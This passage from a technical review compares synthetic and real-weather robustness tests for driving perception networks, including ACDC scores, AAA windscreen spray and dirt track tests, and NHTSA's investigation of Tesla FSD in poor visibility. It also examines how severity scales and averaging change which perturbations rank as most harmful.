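Fog is the only weather tested both as an image filter and as a rendered condition. With the filter, SegFormer's IoU averaged 0.56 over five severity levels and fell to 0.29 at the worst one. In rendered fog it was 0.365. Nobody matched the densities, so rendered fog's score being below the filter's average doesn't show that it is more harmful, and a slightly stronger filter setting would have given the same score. SegFormer performed poorly in both kinds of fog. Mild changes of light did not lower its score, whether they came from the brightness filter or from the rendered morning, overcast and sunset versions.

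The retraining included no rendered weather, though it apparently included the fog and snow filters. In rain, for which the catalogue has no filter, the network's score rose from 58% to 91% of its clear-weather score. In fog, it rose from 55% to only 72%. Like the lane-keeping experiment, this one had no control network retrained on clean images of the extra scene. The clear-weather score also rose, so some of the gain may come from training on more streets.

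Rendered weather is still artificial, and Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that the improvement may not carry over to real roads.

### What a weather filter leaves out

The simplest omission in artificial weather is distance. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes ImageNet-C's fog, an algorithm meant to stress-test a model, from physical models in which the effect varies with distance, density or visibility. A filter that ignores distance dims near and far cars equally, so near cars are too hard to see and far cars too easy.

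*Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick, 2025) describes a typical set of filters in unusual detail. The fog filter removes 40% of the colour saturation, tints the image blue and adds 2,000 faint blobs. The blobs are placed at random, regardless of distance, so they can cover a nearby bumper and miss a distant lorry. The rain filter darkens and blurs the image but does not make the road look wet. It draws up to three sets of 100 to 500 slanting lines and imitates drops on the windscreen with blobs that are smaller and sharper than those in the fog filter.

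A wet road reflects tail lights and bright sky, and painted lines can disappear into the glare. *Rain Beyond Streaks* (2026) presents a method that draws the wet surface as well as the falling rain. Two older kinds of synthetic rain left segmentation scores closer to the clear-weather level than photographs of real rain did, so they probably understate the harm. Training on the new images helped mainly with ground surfaces such as road and pavement, which fits the idea that the older images fell short because they left out the wet road.

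A filter that draws snowflakes in the air does not hide lane markings the way snow lying on the road does. The snow filter used by Shapiro and colleagues also overexposes bright areas to imitate settled snow, but this only makes white lines whiter.

Darkening an image is also a crude imitation of night. Leta, Kyrkou and colleagues (2026) note in *LiDSeg* that night images have uneven artificial lighting and sensor noise that depends on the signal. They compared clear images with degraded ones and found that fog, rain and snow change the three colour channels similarly (correlations above 0.8), while the changes at night are less alike (about 0.5).

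A filter that adds artificial weather to an image also can't change the traffic in it. Drivers slow down in fog, cyclists stay at home in snow, and headlights come on. These changes can make a scene easier or harder for the system to interpret, apart from the weather's direct effect on the image.

### Photographs taken in bad weather

The most widely used real test is ACDC. To build it, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) recorded several days of video in Switzerland, mostly in towns, and kept only the stretches where the bad conditions were intense. From these they chose 1,000 images each of fog, rain and snow and 1,006 of night. Each recording contains only one of the four conditions, so the foggy images are all from dry days. The snow images show falling snow, snow on the ground or both.

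The team also drove every route again in clear weather and matched the images by GPS position. Annotators first labelled what they could recognise in the bad-weather image, then used the clear image and the surrounding video to fill in areas that were too dark or hazy to identify. A network is therefore scored even on things a person couldn't make out in the bad-weather image. The work took 3.3 hours per image on average, or more than 13,000 hours in total.

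Earlier collections were much smaller. Foggy Driving has 101 labelled images, Foggy Zurich has 40, and Dark Zurich, which contains only night images, has 201. BDD100K has 1,346 labelled images of bad conditions, but Sakaridis and colleagues consider the labels unreliable.

Recent scores on ACDC come from networks trained with and without bad-weather images. Bai, Zhuge and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation*, trained a network called SIFR on clear Cityscapes images only. Shapiro and colleagues used REIN, a method for adapting a large pretrained network, once with clear images only and once with ACDC's bad-weather images added. Leta and colleagues also trained on the bad-weather images. The table shows the class-averaged IoU in percent, with an older network, RobustNet, for comparison.

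| Network | Source of the scores | Bad-weather photographs in training | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustNet (2021) | Bai and colleagues | No | 64.3 | 56.0 | 49.8 | 24.3 |
| SIFR | Bai and colleagues | No | 83.7 | 74.2 | 75.3 | 57.9 |
| REIN | Shapiro and colleagues | No | 83.5 | 78.7 | 77.0 | 57.8 |
| REIN | Shapiro and colleagues | Yes | 85.5 | 82.4 | 82.5 | 62.1 |
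| LiDSeg | Leta and colleagues | Yes | 74.0 | 78.6 | 77.2 | 64.6 |

Night is the hardest condition in every row, usually by a wide margin. The order of rain, snow and fog is not settled. Of these three, LiDSeg did best in rain and worst in fog on ACDC's 2,000 test images. On the 406 validation images the order was reversed, with scores of about 77 in fog, 74 in snow and 70 in rain.

These results don't fit well with the rankings from filters. In the tests by Kamann and Rother, one of the stronger networks of 2019 had an IoU of 18.8 in artificial snow. Most of the older networks that Bai and colleagues list scored close to 50 in real snow. Their designers built them to cope with unfamiliar conditions, which accounts for some of the gap, but snow at ImageNet-C strength is probably also much harsher than the snow in ACDC. ImageNet-C has no filter that darkens the image, so a study that uses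 only its 15 corruptions can't show that night is the worst condition. RoboBEV does include darkness, and most of its 3D detectors still did worst in artificial snow.

ACDC can't settle the matter for lane keeping, because it uses the same classes as Cityscapes, which don't separate lane markings from the road.

### Same scene, known severity

Real photographs can also be seriously misleading about the effects of weather. When Shapiro and colleagues trained an object detector on all of ACDC, its average precision was 53.0 in fog, 47.0 in snow, 36.1 in rain, 32.3 in clear weather and 25.6 at night. Taken literally, these scores would mean that fog improves detection by more than 20 points compared with clear weather.

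The team found the cause in the contents of the images. The clear photographs have the highest proportion of small objects. Clear and night scenes also contain many more objects of the kinds that are hard to detect, while foggy scenes have fewer and larger ones. Sakaridis and colleagues also mounted the camera behind the windscreen in fog, rain and snow but in front of it at night and in clear weather. A score for real fog therefore reflects other differences between the drives as well as the fog itself.

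A filter avoids this because it changes only the weather. Leta and colleagues say exactly aligned real pairs are nearly impossible to capture, since nobody can photograph the same moving traffic at the same instant in both clear and bad weather. In DRIVE-C, Aher could align every corrupted clip with its clean original pixel by pixel and store the settings used to make it, such as the brightness of the fog or the angle of the rain.

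Because the severity of artificial weather is known, researchers can also trace how losses grow with it. Meteorologists usually define visibility as the distance at which contrast falls to 5%, which is about 3/β for fog of density β. The three densities of Foggy Cityscapes correspond to visibilities of about 600, 300 and 150 metres. In the comparison by Leta and colleagues, SegFormer scored 81.0 in clear weather and 70.5, 66.1 and 62.3 at these densities, so more than half of its loss came with the thinnest fog. IBNet, an older design, fell from 76.5 to 72.4, 67.9 and 59.5, with most of its loss at the higher densities. ACDC sorts its photographs by condition, not density, so it can't show such differences.

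*FogDrive* (2026) extends this approach to driving scenes in CARLA, with fog at three calibrated densities for camera and LiDAR. The paper recommends checking any result against real measurements before applying it to real fog.

### Agreement between filters and photographs

ImageNet-C and later tests rest on the assumption that artificial corruptions can stand in for real ones. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues checked this assumption for street scenes in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025). They took segmentation networks in 26 combinations of architecture and backbone, all trained on clear Cityscapes images, and scored them on ACDC and on the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at severity level 3.

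| Filter | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The correlation is high if the networks that do well under the filter also do well in the photographs. It does not measure whether the filter or real snow lowers scores more. If real snow lowered every network's score by exactly half as many points as the filter did, the correlation could still be perfect. The snow filter can therefore be a good way to choose between two networks even if it gives a poor estimate of how well either will perform in real snow.

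Part of the agreement probably arises because stronger networks tend to do better on any image, and these networks range from UNet, published in 2015, to InternImage, published in 2023. But this should also have raised the correlation for fog, which remained low. If the 26 networks are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is roughly −0.04 to 0.65 for fog and 0.72 to 0.94 for snow, so the fog filter may have no predictive value.

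The frost filter, which lays a half-transparent picture of ice over the scene, predicted performance in real fog better than the fog filter did. This counts against the fog filter, because the networks evidently differ enough in real fog for a filter to predict the difference. The brightness filter's weak result for night is easier to explain, because that filter makes images lighter.

Each network's lowest score under any of the 15 filters predicted its ACDC score slightly better than its average score across them did. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a larger benchmark, also concludes that synthetic corruptions can serve as a proxy for real conditions, but it comes from the same research group, so it is not independent confirmation. Both studies concern segmentation. The nearest equivalent for lane detectors is the work of Zhang and colleagues, in which shadows and reflections did the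 most harm both in the simulator and in photographs.

Better calibration against real images might help. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, keeps each level of artificial rain and snow within the range of real bad-weather images on two measures of appearance. Its developers point out that this checks only appearance, and doesn't show that models would rank the same in real weather.

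### Training on artificial weather

Another way to judge a filter is to train a model on filtered images and test it in real weather. Shapiro and colleagues did this with REIN. Adding filtered images to the clear ones raised its score by 2.8 points at night, 0.9 in rain and 0.8 in snow, but lowered it by 0.2 in daytime fog. Adding real bad-weather photographs instead raised it by 4.3 points at night, 3.7 in rain, 5.6 in snow and 2.1 in fog. The filters therefore gave about two thirds of the photographs' gain at night and none of it in fog. The photographs also brought new streets and new objects, so the difference isn't entirely due to unrealistic filters.

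Other studies of fog have also produced contradictory results. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) compared detectors trained on synthetic fog with one trained only in clear weather. The clear-weather detector was marginally better on photographs of real fog. Leta and colleagues had more success with segmentation. Trained on synthetic fog alone, one version of LiDSeg scored 53.5 on Foggy Zurich and 50.4 on Foggy Driving, compared with 46.8 and 49.9 for the best earlier methods in their comparison.

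However, the same version of LiDSeg scored 74.2 in the densest synthetic fog, only 2.5 points below its clear-weather score. It scored more than 20 points lower in real fog. Fog may not explain the whole gap, because the two sets of real photographs contain only 141 images in total and come from other roads and cameras. Testing the network on clear-weather photographs from the same roads and cameras would show how much of the gap is due to fog.

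## Production cars on test tracks and in crash investigations

Tests of production cars involve real windscreens, wipers and brakes, and in some cars radar. On a test track in 2021, spraying water on the windscreen made some cars leave their lane and made one model hit a stationary target repeatedly, while a dirty windscreen did little harm. The main official investigation of crashes in poor visibility concerns glare, fog and airborne dust, which the track test did not cover.

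### Water and dirt on the windscreen

In *Effect of Environmental Factors on ADAS Sensor Performance* (2021), the American Automobile Association (AAA) tested four 2020 models on a closed course in California. To imitate rain, AAA used a nozzle to spray a litre of water a minute over the windscreen while the wipers ran at medium speed. By a rough estimate, a windscreen collects that much at 72 km/h in heavy rain of 15 to 20 millimetres an hour. The road and the radar sensors stayed dry, and no rain fell in front of the car, so the test covered only the water on the glass.

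To imitate dirt, the team dipped a 15-centimetre square stamp with a random pattern of raised spots into a mixture of dirt and insect particles, then pressed it onto the glass in front of the camera.

In the lane-keeping test, each car drove at 72 km/h along about 580 metres of nearly straight lane, 3.7 metres wide. The driver relaxed their grip and let the car steer, and the run ended early if the car left the lane. In the braking test, the car approached a soft dummy car at 40 or 56 km/h, and the driver didn't brake. AAA planned four runs for every combination of car, condition and speed. It learned afterwards that the Volkswagen's automatic braking relies only on radar, so it left out that car's braking results.

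The table shows the number of runs in which the car left the lane or hit the dummy. One set of dry, clean runs was the baseline for both conditions.

| Car | Left the lane: baseline | Left the lane: spray | Left the lane: dirt | Collision: baseline | Collision: spray | Collision: dirt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buick Enclave | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Hyundai Santa Fe | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
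| Toyota RAV4 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 8 | 5 of 6 | 0 of 8 |
| Volkswagen Tiguan | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | radar only | radar only | radar only |
| Total | 1 of 16 | 6 of 16 | 2 of 16 | 2 of 24 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 24 |

AAA's headline figure for lane keeping is higher, at 69%. With the spray on, the car crossed a lane marking in 11 of 16 runs. Only six runs ended early, so in the other five the car presumably crossed the line and came back. AAA doesn't report how often the car crossed a marking in the baseline runs, so it is unclear how much of the 69% the water caused.

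The departures are easier to compare, but four of the six with spray came from the Tiguan. Excluding the Tiguan, there were two departures in 12 runs with spray and one in 12 without. The Buick already swung from side to side on a dry windscreen, and swung more widely and more often with the spray on. The Hyundai drove too far to the left at first, then returned to its usual path while the water was still running.

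AAA also correlated the path of each run with the car's average baseline path, but this is a poor measure of harm for a car that weaves. If a car weaves identically in two runs but half a cycle out of step, the two paths have a correlation of −1, although the car drove equally well in both. AAA acknowledges this problem for the Buick, whose correlations were all negative when the spray was on.

### Late and weak braking

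AAA reports collisions in 17% of the spray runs at 40 km/h and none of the baseline runs. At 56 km/h, it reports collisions in 33% of the spray runs and 17% of the baseline runs. The spray figure at 40 km/h should be 20%, because the team cancelled two of the 12 planned runs after the Toyota had hit the dummy twice, and AAA counted the cancelled runs as if the car had stopped in time.

Nearly all the extra collisions involved the Toyota. The Buick and the Hyundai together had one collision in 16 runs with spray and two in 16 without. AAA suspects that 56 km/h is close to the highest speed at which such systems can avoid a collision, which would explain why the Buick touched the dummy even with a clean windscreen.

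In all five of its collisions, the Toyota warned the driver at about the usual distance, so it had detected the dummy. In one run at 40 km/h, it began to brake only 7 metres from the dummy instead of the usual 18. In the other four, it began to brake at the normal point but lost too little speed. The worst impact was at 36 km/h, after the car had begun to brake 23 metres from the dummy.

The road was dry, so poor tyre grip can't explain this. The camera may have lost the dummy between wiper strokes, and the software may then have eased off the brakes, but AAA did not investigate the cause.

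The dirt caused no collisions in 24 runs. One likely reason is that the specks sat a few centimetres from a lens focused on the road. A speck that close is far out of focus, and unless it is larger than the lens opening, it dims part of the picture instead of hiding it. In Guo and Song's experiments, where dirt raised a planner's collision rate, the patch covered about a third of the image and lay over the hazard.

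AAA tested no denser pattern of dirt and describes both of its test conditions as moderate. The results therefore support ranking water as more harmful than dirt only in the amounts tested and for these four cars. The tests did not measure the effects of low sun, which AAA deliberately avoided, or of darkness, since the baseline was daylight. The cars were 2020 models, whose software is now several generations old.

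### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a level 2 system that relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it also introduced what the regulator calls a degradation detection system, software meant to detect when the camera images are too poor and alert the driver.

On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE24031 into how FSD performs in poor visibility. The evaluation's opening summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), describes four crashes in which a Tesla with FSD engaged had entered an area of sun glare, fog, airborne dust or similar conditions. One car struck and killed a pedestrian. The evidence came from reports that manufacturers must file under a standing order when a car crashes with driver assistance in use.

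On 18 March 2026, the agency raised the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. It published a closing summary of the first stage (NHTSA, 2026) and an opening summary of the second (NHTSA, 2026), both under the same title as before.

| | October 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 4 | 9 |
| Fatal crashes | 1 | 1 |
| Cars covered (estimate) | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |
| Alleged defect | Failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility | Failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately |

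The later figure is higher because it includes the 2025 and 2026 model years. It is an estimate of how many cars have the system, not of how many have shown a fault. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents that it considers potentially related.

The change in the alleged defect is more important. The agency first asked whether FSD reacts properly to poor visibility, and now asks whether the system detects the problem and warns the driver. A system could drive badly in fog without having this second defect if it warned the driver in time.

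NHTSA found that, in the crashes it reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes of the same kind. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. At 110 km/h a car covers about 60 metres in two seconds, so an alert a second or two before impact leaves the driver little room to stop.

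These findings come from a defect investigation that is still in progress. The agency writes that the data "raise concerns" but has not concluded that the cars are defective. Transport Topics, a US trade newspaper, reported in March that an engineering analysis could provide the basis for a recall.

### Tesla's reply

Tesla told NHTSA that an update to the degradation detection system might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. That doesn't necessarily mean the update would have prevented them, and it apparently would have made no difference in the other six. Tesla began work on the update on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened the previous November. In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

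Tesla also said that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly. The agency believes this may have led to under-reporting, in which case nine is a minimum.

During an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla said that a method called direct photon counting eliminates the degradation that glare causes. The name suggests that the software works from raw sensor readings instead of a processed picture. This could help where processing discards detail in very bright areas, but not where the light has saturated the sensor.

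NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, a letter dated 2 July 2026, asked Tesla for the tests behind this claim and for the distances at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. For each crash, it also asked for the number and type of visibility alerts and the time between the last alert and the impact. These figures would show how the warnings failed much more precisely than the public summaries do.

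NHTSA also asked about a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It asked what Tesla had done to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes had made the system miss more real problems.

Both questions involve a problem with any such detector, which is that false alerts can outnumber correct ones when dangerous conditions are rare. Suppose visibility is dangerously poor in one minute of driving out of 500, and the detector gives a false alert in 1% of the other minutes. Over 500 minutes, the driver receives about five false alerts and at most one correct one, and may learn to ignore them all. Raising the detector's threshold reduces the false alerts, but the alert for real glare then comes later or not at all.

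The agency wrote that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle, or that they were responsible for intervening. It asked Tesla whether 15 public statements about the system were accurate. In one, chief executive Elon Musk said that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions".

Outsiders can check little of Tesla's side of the case. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), the company asked NHTSA to permanently withhold the marked parts of its first answers, arguing that competitors would profit from them. A later response has no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025).

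The July 2026 letter names one internal Tesla document, "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers it particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system, but its contents are not public. Radar might have helped in some of the crashes, because fog, dust and glare affect it far less than they affect a camera, but NHTSA has not published evidence that radar would have prevented any of them.

Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave the company until 23 September to complete eight of the 24 answers, including the one about individual crashes. By early December, NHTSA had apparently neither closed the analysis nor requested a recall.

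### Why crash reports don't rank conditions

In its track test, AAA compared the same car on the same road with and without spray, so a consistent difference was probably due to the water. But it tested four cars with only four runs each, at moderate speeds, with no other traffic. NHTSA's crash investigation files document real collisions on public roads, including a fatal one, but they can't show what the same car would have done in the same place in clear air.

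To rank conditions by danger, researchers would need the crash rate in each:

crash rate in a condition = crashes in that condition / distance driven in that condition

NHTSA's public summaries don't break down the nine crashes by condition or give the distances driven in each. Both are needed to compare the risks. If, for example, six crashes happened in glare and three in fog, but cars with FSD engaged drove ten times as far in glare, fog would be five times as dangerous per kilometre despite having half as many crashes.

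In July, the agency asked Tesla for its cars' monthly mileage since July 2024, split by model and by driving mode, such as FSD or manual driving. It didn't ask for mileage by weather or light, so even a complete answer would not show whether fog is worse than glare. The data would also start after the fatal crash.

Small crash counts would also make such a ranking less reliable. If three crashes happened in fog, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number over a period of that length would be 0.6 to 8.8, assuming crashes occur independently. A difference between three crashes and six could easily be due to chance.

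NHTSA's investigation is also likely to include few crashes at night or in the rain. In its July letter, NHTSA defines reduced visibility as circumstances "that the vehicle cannot clear", and notes that wipers may clear ordinary rain and headlights may deal with darkness. Yet water on the windscreen did the most harm in AAA's test, and night was the hardest condition for segmentation networks in real photographs.

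A misaligned camera would hardly fit the definition either, because nothing obscures the road. If a camera one degree out of alignment made a car drift out of its lane, investigators would have no reason to file the crash under poor visibility. So the absence of geometric faults from these files doesn't contradict the simulator tests, in which shifting and scaling the image did the most harm to lane keeping.

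A crash requires both the system and the driver to fail. In thick fog, a driver can tell that visibility is poor and may slow down or switch the system off. Low sun can blind the driver and the camera at once, so neither can compensate for the other. Crash reports will therefore over-represent conditions that impair both, while an image benchmark measures only the effect on the model.

Broader crash counts don't solve these problems. In *Tesla's record month*, Lambert (2026) counted 236 US crashes in July 2026 with Tesla's driver assistance in use, four of them fatal. The total covers both FSD and Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system, and isn't limited to poor visibility. It shows that the nine crashes are a small, selected group, but not whether the systems became more dangerous, because a fleet that drives more can have more crashes at the same level of risk.

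Hill and Parkinson (2026) point out in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* that redactions in the federal records limit what the public can learn from them. In a letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) described dangerous gaps in the agency's safety data collection and accused Tesla of using misleading and incomplete statistics to promote FSD.

The nine crashes also don't show that FSD is worse than a human driver in glare or fog, since people crash in these conditions too. That comparison would require the distances that FSD and people drive in them. NHTSA doesn't need the comparison for its current question, because a system that gives no warning when its cameras stop working properly can be defective even if it crashes less often than people do.

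### Glare and dust as image perturbations

Glare and airborne dust are two of the three conditions that NHTSA names, but neither is among the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C or the eight of RoboBEV. Both benchmarks include brightness, but it affects an image differently from glare. Some newer tests, such as those by Aher and by Guo and Song, include glare.

A simple model of glare adds stray light G to each pixel, up to the brightest value the image can hold:

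I′(x, y) = min(255, I(x, y) + G(x, y))

A little stray light, like a mild brightness filter, leaves the difference in brightness between a lane marking and the asphalt unchanged. But if the marking has brightness 200, the asphalt has brightness 50 and stray light near the sun adds 210, both reach the maximum of 255 and the marking vanishes. No later processing of that image can recover it. A test in which brightness changes do little harm is therefore no evidence that a car can cope with low sun.

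Dust resembles fog in that it scatters light, but it often forms a cloud with clear air on either side. The usual fog formula assumes that the density β is the same everywhere. For dust, the fraction of light that gets through depends on the density at each point s along the line of sight:

t = e^(−∫β(s) ds)

A cloud 10 metres thick with a density of 0.3 per metre lets through 5% of the light from anything behind it. A car just beyond the cloud, 30 metres away, has as little contrast as a car 100 metres away in even fog with a density of 0.03 per metre. A cloud like this can hide the road within a second or two, while fog often thickens more gradually. Testing a system on separate foggy photographs doesn't show whether it detects such a sudden loss of visibility in time to warn the driver.

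## How severity scales, averages and metrics change the ranking

The ranking of perturbations by harm depends partly on how strong experimenters make each one, which results they average, and what they count as harm. Different but equally reasonable choices can reverse the order, even within a single study's data.

### Fixed settings

Most benchmarks number their severity levels from 1 to 5, but each number only identifies a setting in the software. For Gaussian noise, the setting is the standard deviation of the pixel errors, and for fog it is the thickness of the haze. These settings have no common scale, so level 3 fog and level 3 noise can't be assumed to be equally severe.

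The same setting can also affect two images differently. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) point out that extra brightness makes objects easier to see in a dark image and harder to see in a bright one.

Fu and colleagues used one fixed strength for each corruption in their main comparison of planners, then repeated some tests at higher strengths. In the main comparison, snow was the worst corruption for ReCogDrive-2B, which lost 5.8 points in snow and 3.4 under blur with a radius of 4 pixels. With a blur radius of 6 pixels, it lost 10 points, making blur the worst corruption instead.

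OneVL lost 0.8 points when the noise had a standard deviation of 25 brightness levels, and 4.1 points when the standard deviation was 50. Among the five corruptions that the team later strengthened, noise rose from third place at the original strengths to practically tied with blur for first at the higher ones.

### Division by a reference model's errors

Hendrycks and Dietterich knew that their corruptions were not equally difficult. To keep the hardest ones from dominating the average, they divided a network's errors by those of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012:

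CE(c) = Σ E(s, c) / Σ E_AlexNet(s, c), summed over the five severity levels s

E(s, c) is the share of images the network misclassifies under corruption c at level s. The average of the 15 values is the *mean corruption error*, or mCE, usually given as a percentage.

This score is useful for comparing networks, but it removes much of the information needed to compare corruptions. AlexNet scores 100 on every corruption by definition. ResNet-50, a later classifier, scores 57 for brightness, 80 for Gaussian noise and 89 for frosted glass. The 89 means that ResNet-50 improved on AlexNet least under frosted glass, though it may make more errors under another corruption.

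The same calculation would change which corruption ranks worst for a driving planner. OneVL lost 2.80 points in snow and 0.75 when the images were dimmed to half brightness, while ReCogDrive-2B lost 5.77 and 0.53. Dividing OneVL's losses by ReCogDrive-2B's gives normalised losses of 0.49 in snow and 1.42 under dimming. Dimming would then rank as OneVL's worst corruption, although it lowers the planner's score by about a quarter as many points as snow does.

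A second version of the score subtracts each network's error on clean images first:

relative CE(c) = Σ [E(s, c) − E(clean)] / Σ [E_AlexNet(s, c) − E_AlexNet(clean)]

The ResNet classifiers were no more robust than AlexNet once Hendrycks and Dietterich subtracted each network's error on clean images. Without that subtraction, ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7 suggests a large gain in robustness over AlexNet, but its clean error is also much lower, at 23.9% compared with 43.5%.

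Normalised scores from different papers may not be comparable either. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports a plain average error alongside the mCE and notes that researchers have processed the ImageNet-C images in slightly different ways. It takes the AlexNet errors used to normalise the mCE from another paper. Driving research has no agreed reference model, so a normalised score is hard to interpret unless the study also publishes the reference model's errors.

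### The limit of human interpretation

A third approach sets the highest severity level by what people can still understand. Lambertenghi and colleagues set their levels this way by eye. For the later description of the software, Leonhard and colleagues had three assessors independently identify the point at which they could no longer confidently choose a suitable driving action. They then set the maximum just below the point on which all three agreed.

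The top level then has a practical meaning, because a person could still drive with such an image. But people and networks tolerate different perturbations. A person easily understands a road scene that has shifted well to one side, so this method permits large shifts, even though a steering network may leave the lane after a much smaller one. The high failure rate for translation in the simulators may partly reflect the large shifts allowed.

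The software sets the levels of its moving overlays differently, by opacity alone, whether or not a person could still see the road. Level 5 smoke and level 5 noise therefore don't even have a common limit based on what a person can see.

Hu and colleagues measured human tolerance instead of relying on a few assessors. About 2,000 people saw photographs for 200 milliseconds each and decided whether they showed a car. The team altered the photographs in eight ways and measured the damage as

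visual change = 1 − VIF

Visual information fidelity (VIF) estimates how much of the original picture's information a viewer can still see. The visual change is 0 if the alteration is invisible or improves the picture, and close to 1 if almost none of that information remains. For each alteration, the team looked for the point where people's accuracy fell significantly.

| Alteration | Visual change that people tolerated |
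|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 |
| Contrast | 0.77 |
| Random colour changes | 0.48 |

The eighth, a shift of the red, green and blue values, had a limit of 0.82. Even on a scale designed around human vision, perturbations with the same value are not equally difficult for people. At a visual change of 0.6, people recognised cars in blurred photographs about as well as in the originals, but did worse when the colours had changed.

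Hu and colleagues used these limits to set a requirement that software must not lose accuracy when images are altered within the range that people tolerate. They tested 13 image classifiers and found weaknesses that other methods had missed. However, the test is very strict. ResNet-50 failed for Gaussian noise although its estimated accuracy fell by only 0.45 percentage points. Passing requires 95% confidence that there is no loss at all, so even a network whose accuracy did not change would usually fail.

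The limits also apply only to the task and the kind of image used to test people. For small, low-resolution images, the limit for frost was 0.61 instead of 0.84. A lane-keeping system would need its own experiment, in which people judge where the lane goes.

Testing at five severity levels can also miss a weakness that lies between or beyond them. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested image classifiers over the whole range from an intact picture to an unrecognisable one. It found a larger gap in robustness between networks and people than earlier benchmarks had suggested.

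### Physical units and sensor health

Researchers can also state severity in physical units, such as metres of visibility or degrees of camera misalignment. Other teams can then reproduce the setting, and engineers can check how often it occurs on the road. But physical units don't put different faults on one scale. To compare the severity of 150 metres of visibility with that of two degrees of misalignment, researchers must first decide what harm to measure.

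DRIVE-C is meant to provide a common scale. Aher gave all 12 corruptions the same five severity values (0.08, 0.18, 0.35, 0.55 and 0.75). Each clip also has a Global Sensor Health Index between 0 and 1.

Aher calculates this index from the severity value and a fixed weight for each corruption, not from the corrupted image. The formula makes the index fall steadily as severity rises, so that pattern can't confirm that the index measures how badly a corruption damages the image.

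Aher also tested a network that estimates the index from the video. Its estimates had a correlation of only 0.34 with the calculated values across all 610 clips. It gave the mildest fog an average health of 0.06 and the strongest sensor noise 0.46. It also rated two clean night clips as unhealthy, so it is too unreliable to show that mild fog is worse than strong noise. Its results do suggest that perturbations with the same severity number do not necessarily affect a model similarly.

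None of the four approaches makes severity levels equal. Physical units are the best basis for comparing studies because other teams can reproduce them. Human limits are more useful for deciding how strong the strongest test should be.

### Averages over severity levels

In the segmentation results of Lambertenghi and colleagues, the ranking of perturbations reverses between severity levels, which the average doesn't show. The table gives SegFormer's IoU for five perturbations, averaged over the five severity levels and at the least and most harmful level. Its IoU on clean images was 0.66.

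| Perturbation | Least harmful level | Average | Most harmful level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Fog | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| False colour | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Poisson noise | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Phase scrambling | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.23 |

On average, fog is milder than Poisson noise, with an IoU of 0.56 compared with 0.50. At the most harmful level, presumably level 5, fog is slightly worse, at 0.29 compared with 0.32. Thin fog has no measurable effect on the network and dense fog lowers its IoU sharply, whereas even weak Poisson noise causes some loss. Fog and defocus blur have almost the same average IoU but differ widely at the most harmful level.

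The average is more relevant to a car that encounters all five severity levels equally often, but an engineer who wants to know when the system must hand over to the driver needs the result for dense fog. The ranking by average is fairly stable here, because fog becomes worse than Poisson noise overall only if the top level carries about three quarters of the total weight and the other four share the rest equally.

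### Which perturbations belong to a family

A family's average depends on which perturbations researchers include in it. In the Udacity simulator, the average success rate for the five weather perturbations was 67%. Two of the five, brightness and contrast, could just as well count as colour and tone perturbations. Without them, the weather average falls to 51%.

Moving the two also reverses the order of colour changes and weather, although the driving results themselves are unchanged. In the original grouping, colour changes did more harm, with a success rate of 62% compared with 67% for weather. After the move, the rate is 68% for colour changes and 51% for weather.

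In Donkey Car, the same change instead raises the weather average from 86% to 93%, because contrast was the only weather perturbation that did much harm there.

A single extreme perturbation can also determine its family's rank. In the segmentation test, the four distortion perturbations have a mean IoU of 0.58, which makes distortion the second most harmful of six families. Without sample pairing, the mean of the other three is 0.64 and distortion drops to fifth place.

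Validity filters raise a similar problem because they remove perturbations before they are ranked. Some filtering is necessary, since a system should not fail a test for misreading a road that is no longer in the image. But the filter in the simulator tests removed every rotation, which was unnecessary because the severity limit could have excluded only the large angles.

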